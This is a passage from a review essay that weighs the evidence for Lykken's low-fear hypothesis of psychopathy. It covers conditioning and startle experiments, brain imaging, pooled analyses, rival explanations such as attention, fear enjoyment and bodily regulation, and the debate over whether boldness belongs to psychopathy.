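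The low-fear hypothesis predicts that the psychopathic prisoners would sweat less at the warning pattern. As a group they did not, but their responses differed according to how anxious they were in general. Schultz and colleagues divided the psychopathic men at the midpoint of their scores on an anxiety questionnaire, treating the ten less anxious men as primary psychopaths and the nine more anxious men as secondary. The primary psychopaths showed clear fear conditioning, while the secondary psychopaths showed a weaker response. Lykken would have predicted the reverse, since his hypothesis is about the primary type.

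The weak conditioning in earlier studies is the field's best-known evidence for fearlessness, but Schultz and colleagues conclude that it may have come from secondary psychopaths, who are highly anxious. They point out that the 1997 experiment by Arnett and Smith also found weak sweating only among highly anxious psychopaths.

That is hard to reconcile with some of the earlier experiments. Lykken's primary group scored low on his anxiety questionnaire and still sweated less at the buzzer. The psychopathic men in Rothemund's experiment were no more anxious by temperament than the healthy men, so they were not obviously secondary psychopaths. In the Wisconsin prison experiment, the difference in sweating between the two psychopathic subgroups fell just short of significance after only five conditioning trials.

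The result in these ten men shows that some primary psychopaths can learn to fear a signal. This rules out the strongest version of the low-fear hypothesis, in which primary psychopaths cannot acquire a conditioned fear at all, but Lykken's theory requires only that they have less fear than usual. The group is too small to show that primary psychopaths learn this fear as readily as other prisoners, because a moderate deficit could easily go unnoticed.

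The warning pattern was also in the middle of the screen, with little to distract the men from it. This counts in favour of the theory that psychopaths overlook threats rather than fail to fear them.

### What the amygdala can and cannot show

Schultz and colleagues' brain scans contradicted Birbaumer's even more directly. The left amygdala's response differed more between the two patterns in the psychopathic prisoners than in the others, by about one standard deviation, which is a large difference. But part of the gap came from the other prisoners, whose amygdalas showed no significant difference between the patterns. Those prisoners knew which pattern meant a shock, and other brain regions involved in fear did respond. The lack of an amygdala response on a scan is therefore poor evidence that a person has not learned to be afraid, and this applies equally to Birbaumer's ten psychopaths.

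Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, combined 25 brain-imaging studies that used many kinds of task and found that psychopathy was associated with more activity, not less, in a region including the amygdala. They included only studies that had searched the whole brain, which left out those that had looked at the amygdala alone.

Deming, Griffiths and colleagues reviewed studies of another part of the supposed fear circuit, the inner surface of the frontal lobes, in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (2024). Of the 1,573 tests in 101 studies, 85.4% showed no relationship with psychopathy. The remaining 14.6% is more than chance would ordinarily produce, but the positive results were in widely scattered locations. Deming and colleagues add that recent reviews have also found the amygdala to be less consistently related to psychopathy than researchers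 had believed, and that direct replications are lacking.

*Psychopathy: Neurohype and Its Consequences* (2021) compared what forensic commentators wrote about the amygdala with what the imaging studies had found. It concluded that the commentators consistently under-reported null results, which readers of the secondary literature could therefore easily have missed. An essay in Nautilus, *What We Still Get Wrong About Psychopaths*, goes further, claiming that no reliable evidence links psychopathy to brain abnormalities of any kind. The record is too mixed to support that claim, because researchers would also get many small, conflicting studies if a modest difference existed and their samples were too small to detect it reliably.

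Even a consistent amygdala result would need careful interpretation. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* describes an analysis of 91 imaging studies in which the amygdala was no more active during fear than during other emotions. The review notes that several of the studies of felt fear used pictures of things like car accidents, which are unpleasant but not obviously frightening. *Amygdala fMRI*, a critical review of the method, raises a more basic doubt about what such scans can contribute, partly because researchers have questioned whether the same person gets similar results when scanned twice. The sweating and blinking experiments are a better guide to fear in psychopathy than the scans.

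### Fear in childhood and crime in adulthood

Adults who have spent years in prison may react weakly to threats because they have become used to them. The best evidence against this explanation comes from a study in Mauritius that began in the early 1970s and that Yu Gao, Adrian Raine and colleagues reported on in 2010. Researchers measured fear conditioning in 1,795 three-year-olds by recording how much they sweated when they heard a tone that signalled an unpleasant noise.

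Of these children, 137 had a criminal record by age 23. Gao and colleagues compared them with 274 others of the same sex and ethnic background who had faced similar social adversity. At age three, the future offenders had shown weaker fear conditioning than the comparison children. Prison could not have caused that difference, and the matching makes poverty an unlikely explanation.

The study supports one part of Lykken's argument, the link between poor conditioning and breaking the law. Its outcome was a criminal record, not psychopathy, and most people with a criminal record are not psychopaths. The skin responses also don't show why some three-year-olds failed to react. Some may have been less afraid of the noise, and others may have paid little attention to the tone.

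Studies that do measure psychopathic traits in young people have produced conflicting results. Centifanti, Gillespie and Thomson (2021), in *Skin Conductance Responses to a Discrete Threat in Virtual Reality*, review several that found weak skin responses in boys with manipulative or narcissistic traits, but not in callous boys and not in girls. But in a study of 56 young male offenders, callousness was associated with weaker sweating before an unpleasant event that came without warning, and narcissism with stronger sweating.

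Centifanti and colleagues then tested 75 pupils aged 11 to 16 from schools for children with emotional and behavioural difficulties. Teachers rated the pupils' psychopathic traits, and the researchers measured how much the pupils sweated at the first big drop of a virtual-reality rollercoaster. Sweating correlated −.02 with the total psychopathic traits score and −.13 with callousness alone.

These figures are weak evidence about fear. The typical pupil reported enjoying the ride "quite a lot", and a fearless boy who loved the drop could have produced the same recording as a timid boy who hated it.

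### The pooled evidence

*Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* (2025) concludes that most experiments support a weaker fear response to threat in psychopathic people, which favors Lykken's hypothesis, though it also notes the dispute over whether the weakness is emotional. Counting experiments doesn't show how large the effect is, however, and it gives a study of 11 men the same weight as one of 140.

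*Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy*, the 2019 review of male offenders, combined the results statistically. It included only studies that had a trained rater use the PCL-R or its shorter screening version, measured the response to threat in the body or brain, and allowed the results to be separated by factor. Twelve studies with 1,112 men qualified for the analysis of Factor 1, and nine with 801 men for Factor 2.

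Factor 1 correlated −.22 with the response to threat (95% confidence interval −.28 to −.17), meaning that men with more of the interpersonal and affective traits reacted less. This result was fairly consistent across studies. Factor 2 was unrelated to the response, and the correlation for the total PCL-R score was −.05 and not significant.

A correlation of −.22 accounts for about 5% of the variance. Of 100 offenders with above-average Factor 1 scores, roughly 57 would react less than average to a threat, compared with 50 if there were no correlation. The review suggests that offenders with high Factor 1 scores will be unable to learn from unpleasant consequences and therefore need a different kind of treatment. An effect this small cannot justify that conclusion, because about 43 of the 100 would react to a threat at least as strongly as average.

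Of the twelve studies, six measured startle, four measured brain waves and one measured heart rate. Only Veit's measured skin conductance. The pooled figure is therefore largely independent of the shock-anticipation experiments that made the low-fear hypothesis famous. This helps the hypothesis in one respect, because a different set of measurements points in the same direction, but the review cannot show how strong the effect on skin conductance is.

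For seven of the twelve studies, the reviewers also had to work out the correlation from statistical models that included other predictors. Including other predictors can make a link look stronger than it is in the raw scores. For example, researchers often find that Factor 1 is more closely related to weak reactions after they adjust for Factor 2.

In 2025, researchers published a second pooled analysis to test whether the results depend on how psychopathy is measured. They looked for studies that had rated the same people with both a questionnaire and the PCL-R or its screening version. Of 80 otherwise suitable papers, only two reported both. The researchers wrote to the other teams and obtained more data, for a total of eight studies and 131 results. The table compares the main correlations with those from 2019. A negative correlation means that more psychopathic people responded less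 or did worse on the task.

| Psychopathy score | Bodily or brain response to threat, clinician's rating (2019) | Emotional task, clinician's rating (2025) | Emotional task, questionnaire (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −.05 | −.03 | .03 |
| Factor 1 or its nearest equivalent | −.22 | .00 | .02 |
| Factor 2 or its nearest equivalent | −.01 | −.04 | −.02 |

No value in the two right-hand columns differs reliably from zero, and the results did not differ significantly between clinician ratings and questionnaires. These findings do not necessarily overturn the 2019 result, because the 2025 analysis left out bodily recordings and brain scans. Its tasks included naming the emotion in a face, gambling, holding back a button press and deliberately calming down. From its only fear-conditioning study, it used the participants' ratings of the faces, not measurements of their sweating. In the 1993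 startle experiment, psychopathic men also gave ordinary ratings, but their blinks were abnormal.

The two analyses are therefore compatible. Psychopathic people may perform and describe their feelings much as others do while their bodies react somewhat less to a threat. The 2025 figures also come from only eight studies, with results that ranged from moderately negative to moderately positive, so they could mask real effects in opposite directions on different tasks.

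### Small groups and the question of which trait matters

The pooled correlation of −.22 corresponds to a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. With 11 men in each group, as in Rothemund's experiment, a difference must be about twice that large to reach significance. If the true difference were 0.45, an experiment of that size would miss it more than four times in five, and any significant difference it did find would be an overestimate.

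The comparison is not exact, because researchers who contrast extreme psychopaths with healthy volunteers should see a larger gap than exists among prisoners in general. It still explains how competent laboratories could get opposite results, and it is a reason to discount the dramatic findings on both sides, such as Veit's correlation of −.76 and the enlarged amygdala response in Wisconsin.

The experiments also selected their participants differently. Rothemund and colleagues would have classed a man with a PCL-R score of 26 and a high Factor 1 score as a psychopath, but Schultz and colleagues would have excluded him from both of their groups. Some experimenters compared psychopaths with other prisoners, and others compared them with volunteers recruited at a supermarket. When two such experiments produce different results, nobody can tell whether the cause is fear, anxiety, a criminal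 past or chance.

Factor 2 is not linked to responses to threat, which is a problem for Lykken. The 2019 review argues that a lack of fear cannot be the root of psychopathy as a whole if it goes with only half of the traits. In his theory, the fearless child becomes an adult who breaks rules, which is mostly what Factor 2 measures. Lykken could reply that many people break rules for other reasons, including the far more numerous offenders he called sociopaths, and that they would hide the link between fearlessness and rule-breaking. The Mauritius result supports him, since weak conditioning at age three predicted a criminal record. But among adult offenders, impulsive and antisocial conduct is not associated with weaker responses to threat.

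Reduced fear is linked to Factor 1, but Factor 1 combines different traits. Its manipulative half, which includes charm and grandiosity, has something in common with boldness, while its affective half, which includes callousness and lack of remorse, is closer to meanness. Veit and colleagues' results link reduced fear to the affective half, whereas most of the studies of boys that Centifanti and colleagues review link it to the manipulative half. However, an earlier review that included students and members of the public found no reliable difference between the factors in their link to reduced fear.

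Questionnaires can separate boldness from other psychopathic traits more cleanly, and the evidence from them suggests that boldness is the trait linked to weak fear conditioning. Veit and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Raúl López and colleagues, who tested fear conditioning in students and gave them the revised PPI. Most of the students had presumably never been in prison. Weak conditioning was associated with fearless dominance, which includes confidence and resistance to stress, but not with impulsive antisociality.

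## Other explanations of the weak response to threat

A man who sweats very little while waiting for a shock may be unafraid, but he may also be afraid without sweating, thinking about something else, or enjoying the suspense. Researchers have built a theory on each of the last three possibilities, and others have more recently proposed that psychopathic people's brains regulate the whole body poorly. All of these researchers accept that the weak response exists, but they dispute Lykken's reading of it as a lack of fear.

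### Ordinary fear with a weak bodily reaction

In *Parsing fear* (2016), Hoppenbrouwers, Bulten and Brazil complained that researchers had called very different measurements "fear" and treated the results as if they concerned one thing. They split fear into two parts. The automatic part is detecting a threat and reacting to it, for example by sweating, freezing or flinching. The conscious part, as *The Fear Factor* summarises it, is recognising the threat and having the unpleasant feeling that comes with it. After pooling the experiments, they concluded that psychopathic people are impaired in the automatic part, but found the evidence for a weaker feeling of fear far less convincing.

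That conclusion is easy to overstate, because very few researchers have asked psychopathic people how afraid they feel. In *Fearless but anxious?*, Hofmann, Schneider and Mokros (2021) searched for studies of consciously felt fear or anxiety in psychopathy and found 17 that qualified. Five dealt only with anxiety. Another five measured fear with questionnaires on matters such as sensation seeking, which people can answer without being frightened at the time. Only three of the 17 recorded both people's bodily responses and their own accounts of what they felt, and two of those three tested prisoners.

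Patrick led one of the prison studies, published in 1994, in which 54 male prisoners imagined scenes described in frightening sentences. The more antisocial men reported as much fear as the others, but their bodies, especially their hearts, reacted less. Psychopathic people would show this pattern if they felt fear normally but had a weak automatic reaction to threat. Patrick's team suggested instead that words and mental images do little to trigger physical reactions in psychopathic people. If so, the result may not apply to real threats.

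In the other prison study, from 2000, 14 psychopathic men and 16 others watched film clips, and the two groups described similar feelings. But the clip meant to frighten them produced a mixture of moods, as Hofmann and colleagues point out, and 30 men are too few to show that two groups feel equally afraid. By contrast, in a 2011 study of 42 young people aged 10 to 17, those with psychopathic traits recalled feeling fear less often and less strongly than the others.

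A University of Alabama thesis, *An analysis of conscious fear and automatic threat response in psychopathy*, tested both parts of fear in 64 men and women in a county jail. It found almost no relationship between total psychopathy scores and either part. This result is a problem for all the explanations, although the pooled studies of male offenders also found no relationship for total scores and linked a weak bodily response only to Factor 1.

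Defenders of the low-fear hypothesis can question whether psychopathic people report their feelings honestly. Pathological lying is an item on the PCL-R, and a prisoner can learn to describe fear he doesn't feel. Veit and colleagues suspected something similar when the men with the weakest skin responses rated the dangerous face as more unpleasant. But if defenders count a psychopathic man's report of little fear as support and dismiss a report of ordinary fear as a lie, no self-report could count against the hypothesis.

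Lykken's theory suggests a better reply, because it concerns the fear that normally comes before an act and holds the person back. A boy who steals a phone and later says he was scared may have felt fear when he heard footsteps but none when he reached for the phone. Asking people about their fear after a film clip does not test this, but asking them every few seconds during a countdown to a shock would.

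### Attention fixed on something else

Joseph Newman, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, argues that psychopathic people miss threats because they are concentrating on something else. His early evidence came from studies of passive avoidance, which means holding back responses that are punished. Psychopathic offenders do this poorly while pursuing a reward, and they sweat little at signals of punishment. According to *The interplay of attention and emotion* (Larson, Baskin-Sommers and colleagues, 2013), both differences disappear when avoiding punishment is the main task.

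In 2010 Newman and colleagues tested the idea by measuring prisoners' startle blinks. The prisoners looked at red and green letters on a screen, and a red letter meant that a mild shock might follow. The letters and shocks stayed the same while the task changed. When the prisoners had to press a button to indicate the colour, the psychopathic men reacted to red letters as strongly as the others did. When they had to indicate whether the letter was a capital, the other men still reacted to red, but the psychopathic men barely did.

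The result refutes the claim that psychopathic offenders cannot produce a normal defensive reaction. It does not show that they have ordinary fear outside the laboratory, where nobody tells them to watch for danger. It also provides little evidence about learning, because the prisoners did not have to discover through pain which colour was dangerous, whereas the child in Lykken's theory has to learn what leads to punishment.

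Arielle Baskin-Sommers, John Curtin and Newman then tested 87 more prisoners in *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders* (2011). They varied what the men had to attend to and whether the sign of danger came early or late. The psychopathic men's blinks were abnormally weak in only one of the four conditions, when they were concentrating on something else before the sign of danger appeared. The researchers called this an attention bottleneck, meaning that once a psychopathic person has settled on a goal, he takes in little that is irrelevant to it, including threats.

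Larson and colleagues repeated the design in a brain scanner with 24 psychopathic prisoners and 25 others. Each man saw a letter and a coloured box, one a fifth of a second before the other. A red box meant he might get a shock to the ankle. The psychopathic men had a weaker amygdala response than the others only when they had to judge the letter and the letter came first. In that condition they also showed more activity in a part of the frontal lobes that helps people concentrate, and this extra activity statistically accounted for the weaker amygdala response.

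These timing results are the best evidence for the attention theory. If a man is simply less afraid of shocks, he should react less to a red box whether it appears just before the letter or just after it. But the evidence comes from overlapping teams, and an amygdala scan is a doubtful measure of fear. A small deficit could also have gone unnoticed in the other three conditions. *Fearlessness in Psychopathy*, a page on the Wisconsin laboratory's website, overstates the case by calling it "convincingly demonstrated".

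A low-fear theorist can also argue that weak fear caused the inattention, rather than the other way round. Fear normally affects what people notice, so someone who dreads shocks will watch for red even while sorting capitals from small letters. On this view, the psychopathic men overlooked the colour because it did not worry them enough. When the experimenter asked about colour, the instruction drew their attention to it, as fear had done for the other prisoners.

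Experiments with faces have given mixed support to this reply. Hoppenbrouwers, Munneke and colleagues (2017), in *Fearful Faces do Not Lead to Faster Attentional Deployment*, tested students and members of the public. Those high in psychopathic traits could take account of how reliable a face's gaze was as a cue, so they had no general difficulty with context. But fearful faces sped up responses only in people low in these traits. *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* found no such difference between 21 offenders with psychopathy and 43 without, and the correlation between PCL-R scores and the effect of a fearful face was −.04. Both studies tested responses to fear on another person's face, which is different from being afraid.

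The shock countdown is a more serious problem for the attention theory. A prisoner watching the numbers approach 8 has no competing task and can see when the shock will come, yet psychopathic people still sweat less. Newman could reply that the prisoner's own thoughts distract him, but then the theory could explain any weak response, just as the suspicion of lying can explain away any report of fear.

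If psychopathic offenders respond weakly to threats because they overlook them, training might help them notice more of their surroundings. The Wisconsin laboratory reports preliminary evidence from 2015 that such training can reduce the fear deficit. Even a clear success would not settle which theory is right, because learning to look for danger could compensate for a lack of fear as well as for narrow attention.

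### Finding fear pleasant

According to the fear enjoyment hypothesis, danger does arouse people with psychopathic traits, but they find the arousal pleasant. In a 2016 study, 114 students watched exciting and frightening videos and chose adjectives to describe how they felt. Psychopathy scores correlated .24 with positive feelings about the frightening video and −.27 with negative ones. Both correlations are modest, and enjoying a frightening video does not mean someone would enjoy real danger.

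Sabrina Schneider, Miriam Hofmann and Andreas Mokros looked for signs of enjoyment that did not depend on asking people how they felt. In *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal*, they tested 211 members of the public online, 69% of them women. Participants saw pleasant and frightening pictures. One key made the picture and its surroundings grow, as if the person were walking towards it, and the other made them shrink.

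In one part of the task, people had to approach the pleasant pictures and avoid the frightening ones. In the other part they did the reverse, which feels unnatural and slowed them by about 45 milliseconds on average. The researchers predicted that people who enjoy fear would be quicker to approach a frightening picture and slower to avoid one.

Only the first prediction came true. People with higher Factor 1 scores on a questionnaire approached frightening pictures faster, with a correlation of −.20 between score and response time, but they were no slower to avoid them. They also avoided pleasant pictures faster, so some of the effect may have come from being quick whenever the instructions felt unnatural. To check for this, the researchers compared each person's times across the two parts of the task. Higher Factor 1 scores still predicted a smaller difference for frightening pictures but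 not for pleasant ones, though the two psychopathy factors together explained only about 3% of the variance.

The participants' ratings of the pictures produced a larger correlation. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), the frightening pictures averaged 1.78, and Factor 1 correlated .37 with more positive ratings. By these figures, a person with a Factor 1 score two standard deviations above average would rate the pictures at about 2.2. That is well below the midpoint of 4, so "enjoyment" is too strong a word. Such a person dislikes them a little less than other people do, which the low-fear hypothesis also predicts.

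People with high Factor 1 scores also rated the pleasant pictures less positively, with a correlation of −.23. Their feelings may be flatter in general, or they may just avoid the ends of a rating scale. Boldness was unrelated to the ratings of frightening pictures (.00) and almost unrelated to the speed of approaching them (−.05). Schneider and her colleagues conclude that boldness does not include fear enjoyment. The lack of a relationship with the ratings is also a problem for Lykken's side, because people who describe themselves as hard to scare ought to find frightening pictures less unpleasant.

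The same three researchers recorded heart rate in *Is the psychopathic heart beating for fear?* (*Biological Psychology*, 2026). According to Setionago's *People with psychopathic traits don't lack fear—they actually enjoy it* (2026), the participants were 119 adults, again mostly women and none recruited as offenders. They watched first-person videos meant to be frightening, exciting or neutral, and rated their feelings after each one.

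People with more of the core psychopathic traits rated the frightening videos as less negative and more positive, and their heart rates rose more. A faster heart rate predicted a more positive rating of the videos among people high in these traits, but a more negative one among people low in them. This is better evidence for enjoyment than the picture ratings are, because generally weak emotions would not explain it.

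The researchers concluded that "fear is indeed experienced by psychopaths", but their sample probably contained few psychopaths, if any. The heart rate finding also conflicts with an earlier experiment, *Physiological reactivity in response to a fear-induced virtual reality experience*, in which 103 students watched a horror scene through a headset. Students with high Factor 1 scores felt happier afterwards but had reacted little physically. Those researchers took the result as evidence of fearlessness.

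Fowles's version of the low-fear hypothesis ties heart rate to the pursuit of rewards, so it is consistent with a racing heart during a frightening video. On this account, the viewer could be excited but feel little fear.

Part of this disagreement is about the definition of fear. If fear is a state that makes people want to escape, then a pleasant thrill that draws them closer is not fear, and the fear enjoyment hypothesis is a version of the low-fear hypothesis. If fear means any strong arousal in the face of danger, the two hypotheses differ. They also predict different behavior, since a boy who doesn't mind being shouted at will ignore his mother, but one who finds it thrilling may provoke her on purpose.

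### Poor regulation of the body

Philip Deming and Clare Shaffer propose a broader explanation in *Brain evidence of allostatic and interoceptive dysfunction in psychopathy* (2026). They start from the view that brains evolved to run the body, which requires sensing the state of the internal organs and preparing them for what is about to happen. Before a shock, for example, the brain normally raises the heart rate and makes the palms sweat. Deming and Shaffer suggest that psychopathic people's brains do this badly and adjust too little to the situation.

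Their evidence comes from two decades of brain scans, in which they found recurring differences in the network that senses and regulates the body. These included damaged connections between regions and weaker communication between the amygdala and the brain's outer layer. Deming told Dolan that most earlier theories "can be easily folded into our view" because bodily regulation is central to emotion and also guides attention (*What if psychopathic behavior stems from a surprisingly basic physical glitch?*, 2026).

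This theory is hard to test because it can accommodate rival explanations so easily. Deming describes the scan results as "all over the map" and acknowledges that studies usually fail to replicate one another. He and Shaffer suggest that a fault high up in the network could produce inconsistent results further down. That may be true, but then neither consistent nor inconsistent scans would count against the theory.

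Some evidence suggests that the body's reactions are generally weaker in psychopathy. In the second of two studies of ordinary people in *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy*, Buckels, Williams and colleagues (2023) found that those with more psychopathic traits had weaker startle blinks on average across pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures. Their blinks also increased less during unpleasant pictures. Community studies described in *Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy* suggest that people high in psychopathy feel acute pain less intensely, so a standard shock might frighten them less. Rothemund and colleagues adjusted the shock to each man to address this problem and still found weak conditioning.

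Defenders of the low-fear hypothesis can reply that the body's failure to prepare for danger is the physical side of a lack of fear. They can also point to the 1970 experiment in which psychopathic men sweated normally when they stood to lose money. A general fault in regulating the body should have weakened that response too.

### Results that would separate the explanations

Taking several measurements in one session could distinguish between these theories. The blink would help tell enjoyment from dread because, as *In the Blink of an Eye* notes, pleasant emotions weaken it. Suppose psychopathic and other prisoners wait for a shock with nothing else to do, report their feelings honestly as they wait, and later pedal an exercise bicycle. The table gives the results each theory would most naturally predict for the psychopathic prisoners, compared with the others.

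| Explanation | Sweating before the shock | Blink before the shock | Reported feeling | Body's response to exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little fear | Weak | Little stronger than at rest | Little fear | Normal |
| Ordinary feeling, weak reaction | Weak | Little stronger than at rest | Ordinary fear | Normal |
| Narrow attention | Normal | Normal | Ordinary fear | Normal |
| Enjoyment of fear | Normal or strong | Weaker than at rest | Excitement | Normal |
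| Poor bodily regulation | Weak | Weak | Hard to predict | Abnormal |

The existing results do not all fit one explanation. Weak sweating during the countdown counts against narrow attention and enjoyment as complete explanations. But in the 1993 picture experiment, the psychopathic men's weak blinks resembled those of people enjoying what they see, even though the men's ratings of the pictures were ordinary. Attention can also alter the blink, so the men may only have been absorbed in the pictures.

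Different explanations may also be right for different traits. *Emotional and attentional anomalies* (2026) used startle and brain-wave recordings to separate the effects of attention from those of emotion. Petrova (2026) reports in *Brainwaves reveal two different biological roots for psychopathic behavior* that boldness was linked to a change in what people focused on, while meanness was linked to a weaker emotional reaction to distressing images. Disinhibition was linked to neither. The participants came from the general population, so the pattern may not hold in prisoners. If it does, the weaker emotional reaction is linked to meanness rather than to boldness, the trait that sounds most like fearlessness.

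## The case that boldness is part of psychopathy

Boldness sounds like fearlessness because the concept partly comes from Lykken's idea, but its main defenders distinguish the two. Patrick, Fowles, Krueger and Lilienfeld regard low fear as a temperament and boldness as one way that temperament can appear in an adult, mixed with a good deal of social confidence. They can therefore argue that boldness belongs to psychopathy without first winning the dispute over sweating and startle responses.

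### How fearless dominance emerged from the PPI

Lilienfeld and Andrews wrote the PPI's eight subscales to measure eight separate traits, and fearless dominance was not one of them. Other researchers then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of scores that rise and fall together. Stephen Benning, Patrick, Krueger and two colleagues published the best-known analysis in 2003. They found that people who called themselves charming and influential (the Social Potency subscale) also tended to call themselves hard to rattle (Stress Immunity) and hard to scare (Fearlessness). Benning's team later named this group of subscales fearless dominance.

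The subscales in this grouping are less closely related than its name suggests. In the original student data, Fearlessness correlated more strongly with Impulsive Nonconformity than with either of the two subscales it was later grouped with. Berg, Lilienfeld and Sellbom (2017) acknowledge in *The Role of Boldness in Psychopathy* that some researchers have found a different structure in the PPI.

The case for the dimension therefore rests more on what high scorers are like than on how well the subscales fit together. According to Patrick, they report greater well-being, more assertiveness, and less anxiety and depression. They also tend to be more narcissistic, more thrill-seeking and less empathic. The defenders' case depends on these less attractive traits, because without them fearless dominance would look like good mental health.

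### Three traits and where they come from

In *Triarchic conceptualization of psychopathy*, Patrick, Fowles and Krueger (2009) tried to reconcile differing descriptions of psychopathy. Cleckley described patients who were bold and disinhibited, while other writers of his time described criminals who were mean and disinhibited. The PCL-R is closer to the second description. The triarchic model includes boldness, meanness and disinhibition, and lets researchers score each one separately.

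In this model, meanness combines coldness with the aggressive pursuit of what one wants. A mean person may be as energetic in this pursuit as a bold one, but he has no attachments to hold him back.

Patrick traces disinhibition to weaknesses in the higher brain systems that restrain behaviour and regulate emotion, including the prefrontal cortex. People with these weaknesses respond to the present moment and take little account of past experience or future consequences. Twin studies suggest that the causes of disinhibition differ from those of the other two traits.

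Boldness and meanness may both begin with low fear in childhood. Patrick suggests that a child with little fear is more likely to become bold if his parents encourage competence and mastery, or if his brain is unusually good at calming strong emotions. Harsh, punitive parents or early physical or sexual abuse are more likely to make him mean, because they cut him off from other people. Inherited differences probably also play a part.

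Suppose two fearless boys climb onto a shed roof. One father shows his son how to climb safely and takes him to a climbing wall at the weekend. The other beats his son. The boy isn't much afraid of the next beating, and learns mainly that bigger people hurt smaller ones. Thirty years later, the first boy might lead a mountain rescue team and the second might rob people.

In Lykken's account of the hero and the psychopath, the fearless child fails to develop a conscience because punishment makes little impression on him. The triarchic model is similar, but in it low fear leads to callousness only if something else damages the child's connection with other people. This fits the student data, in which fearless people were no more coldhearted than anyone else.

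Patrick presents these developmental paths as likely but not established. To test them properly, researchers would need to measure fear in small children, record how their parents treated them, and follow them into adulthood. The Mauritius study did the first and last of these, but its outcome measure was whether participants had a criminal record, which does not distinguish bold adults from mean ones.

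### Why boldness is not the same as low fear

The boldness scale measures much more than fearlessness. Its 19 items come from a longer inventory with nine subscales. Three of these concern other people (persuasiveness, social assurance and dominance), and three concern emotional life (resiliency, self-assurance and optimism). Only the remaining three (courage, intrepidness and tolerance for uncertainty) deal mainly with danger and the unknown.

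On this measure, a woman who enjoys abseiling in a storm but dreads speaking at meetings could get an average score for boldness. A sales manager who runs every meeting and is untroubled by setbacks could score well above her and count as bold, even if he refuses to climb a ladder. She would probably still have the weaker startle response.

The correlations among the scales also support the distinction. Patrick reports that boldness and meanness correlate at only about .2. If low fear is all that the two traits share, and it contributes equally to both, it would correlate about .45 with each (.45 × .45 is roughly .2) and account for about a fifth of the variance in each. The rest would come from other influences and measurement error. Low fear could account for more of the variance if, as Patrick suggests, upbringing pushes fearless children towards one trait and away from the other, because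 that would lower the correlation between the traits.

The distinction limits what each side can conclude from the laboratory evidence. A weak startle in psychopathic prisoners supports the low-fear hypothesis, but it does not show that optimism and persuasiveness are part of their condition. A bold student with an ordinary startle does not refute the triarchic model either, since his boldness may come from good emotional control. But if studies repeatedly found ordinary fear in bold people, the model's defenders would have to stop describing boldness as an expression of a fearless temperament.

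Some defenders have also moved away from Lykken's belief in a single underlying cause. Lilienfeld, Watts and colleagues (2014), in *Psychopathy Deconstructed and Reconstructed*, describe psychopathy as a mixture of traits that need not correlate highly. They suspect that most of the rival theories explain part of it. Low fear may help explain the charm, dominance and poor morality, while Newman's attention theory may help explain the lack of impulse control. On this view, boldness can belong to psychopathy even though it is almost uncorrelated with disinhibition. The two traits rarely occur together, but people who are high in both are dangerous because of the combination.

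### Cleckley's patients and their mask

The historical argument for boldness has three premises:

1. Cleckley's description is the standard for what "psychopathy" means.
2. Cleckley described his patients as poised and free of nervousness, and he made these qualities part of the condition.
3. Boldness is the trait in modern measures that covers poise and freedom from nervousness.

It follows that a measure without boldness leaves out part of psychopathy.

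Cleckley's book contains plenty of support for the claim about poise. *The Role of Fearless Dominance in Psychopathy* (2012), which Lilienfeld, Patrick and four colleagues wrote in reply to the psychologists Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam, collects the relevant passages. Cleckley wrote that the typical psychopath "tends to embody the concept of a well-adjusted, happy person" and that a direct psychiatric examination finds nothing wrong. Boldness today covers much the same qualities. Murphy and colleagues (2016) list interpersonal poise and reduced anxiety among its traits.

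Other early writers made similar observations. The German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin described a type of swindler who was glib and charismatic. William and Joan McCord had a much darker view of the psychopath than Cleckley did. They thought the essence of psychopathy was an inability to love or feel guilt, yet they too saw little anxiety or inner conflict in the psychopath. Their agreement is useful because their theory did not require a charming or contented patient. Lilienfeld, Patrick and their colleagues concede that such descriptions are only suggestive, since clinicians can share a mistaken impression.

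The argument that boldness is part of psychopathy depends on the psychopath's calm being real. If the calm were an act, as Cleckley's word "mask" can suggest, a questionnaire about real resilience would be measuring the wrong thing. The man who wrote bad cheques and shows no worry about his court date may truly not be worried. The doctor's mistake, a natural one, is to assume that a man so composed must be sound in other ways too.

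In *Cleckley's psychopaths*, Cristina Crego and Thomas Widiger (2016) had people rate the 15 detailed case histories in Cleckley's book on his 16 criteria, 33 traits from later measures and models, and 30 traits of general personality. Fearlessness and boldness were among the 33 later traits, not among Cleckley's criteria. His own criterion was an absence of nervousness, which is a narrower claim because a man who never worries about his debts may still be afraid of a fight.

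This is a fair objection to anyone who reads Lykken's theory back into Cleckley, but the ratings support boldness more than the objection might suggest. Berg and colleagues report that the raters, members of the public, gave superficial charm an average of 4.15 out of 5. It ranked fifth of 18 features, two of Cleckley's criteria having each been split in two. The patients were also rated high on gregariousness, assertiveness, excitement-seeking and low anxiousness. Berg and colleagues do not list fearlessness among the high ratings, so their summary is stronger evidence that Cleckley's patients seemed bold than that they seemed fearless.

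Crego and Widiger collected ratings of well-known psychopaths in a later study, described in the British Psychological Society's magazine, The Psychologist. Eight traits came up repeatedly, including fearlessness, boldness, low anxiousness, assertiveness and dominance. Antagonism also stood out. Crego and Widiger's work therefore weakens the claim that Cleckley made fearlessness a criterion, but it gives little support for removing boldness from the definition of psychopathy.

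Ratings of Cleckley's case histories are limited as evidence because he chose these 15 patients and wrote them up to illustrate his idea of psychopathy. High scores for charm and low scores for anxiety show that he illustrated it consistently, but not how often charm and calm occur among people who lie, exploit others and feel no remorse.

The premise about Cleckley's authority is more problematic. Cleckley did not see his patients as especially cruel or predatory, and Lilienfeld and Watts note in their review that extreme meanness is absent from his typical psychopath. Defining psychopathy by his description would mean including boldness but excluding much of meanness. Few researchers on either side would accept that, so defenders of boldness need a reason to include it beyond its presence in Cleckley's description.

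### Telling psychopathy from antisocial personality disorder

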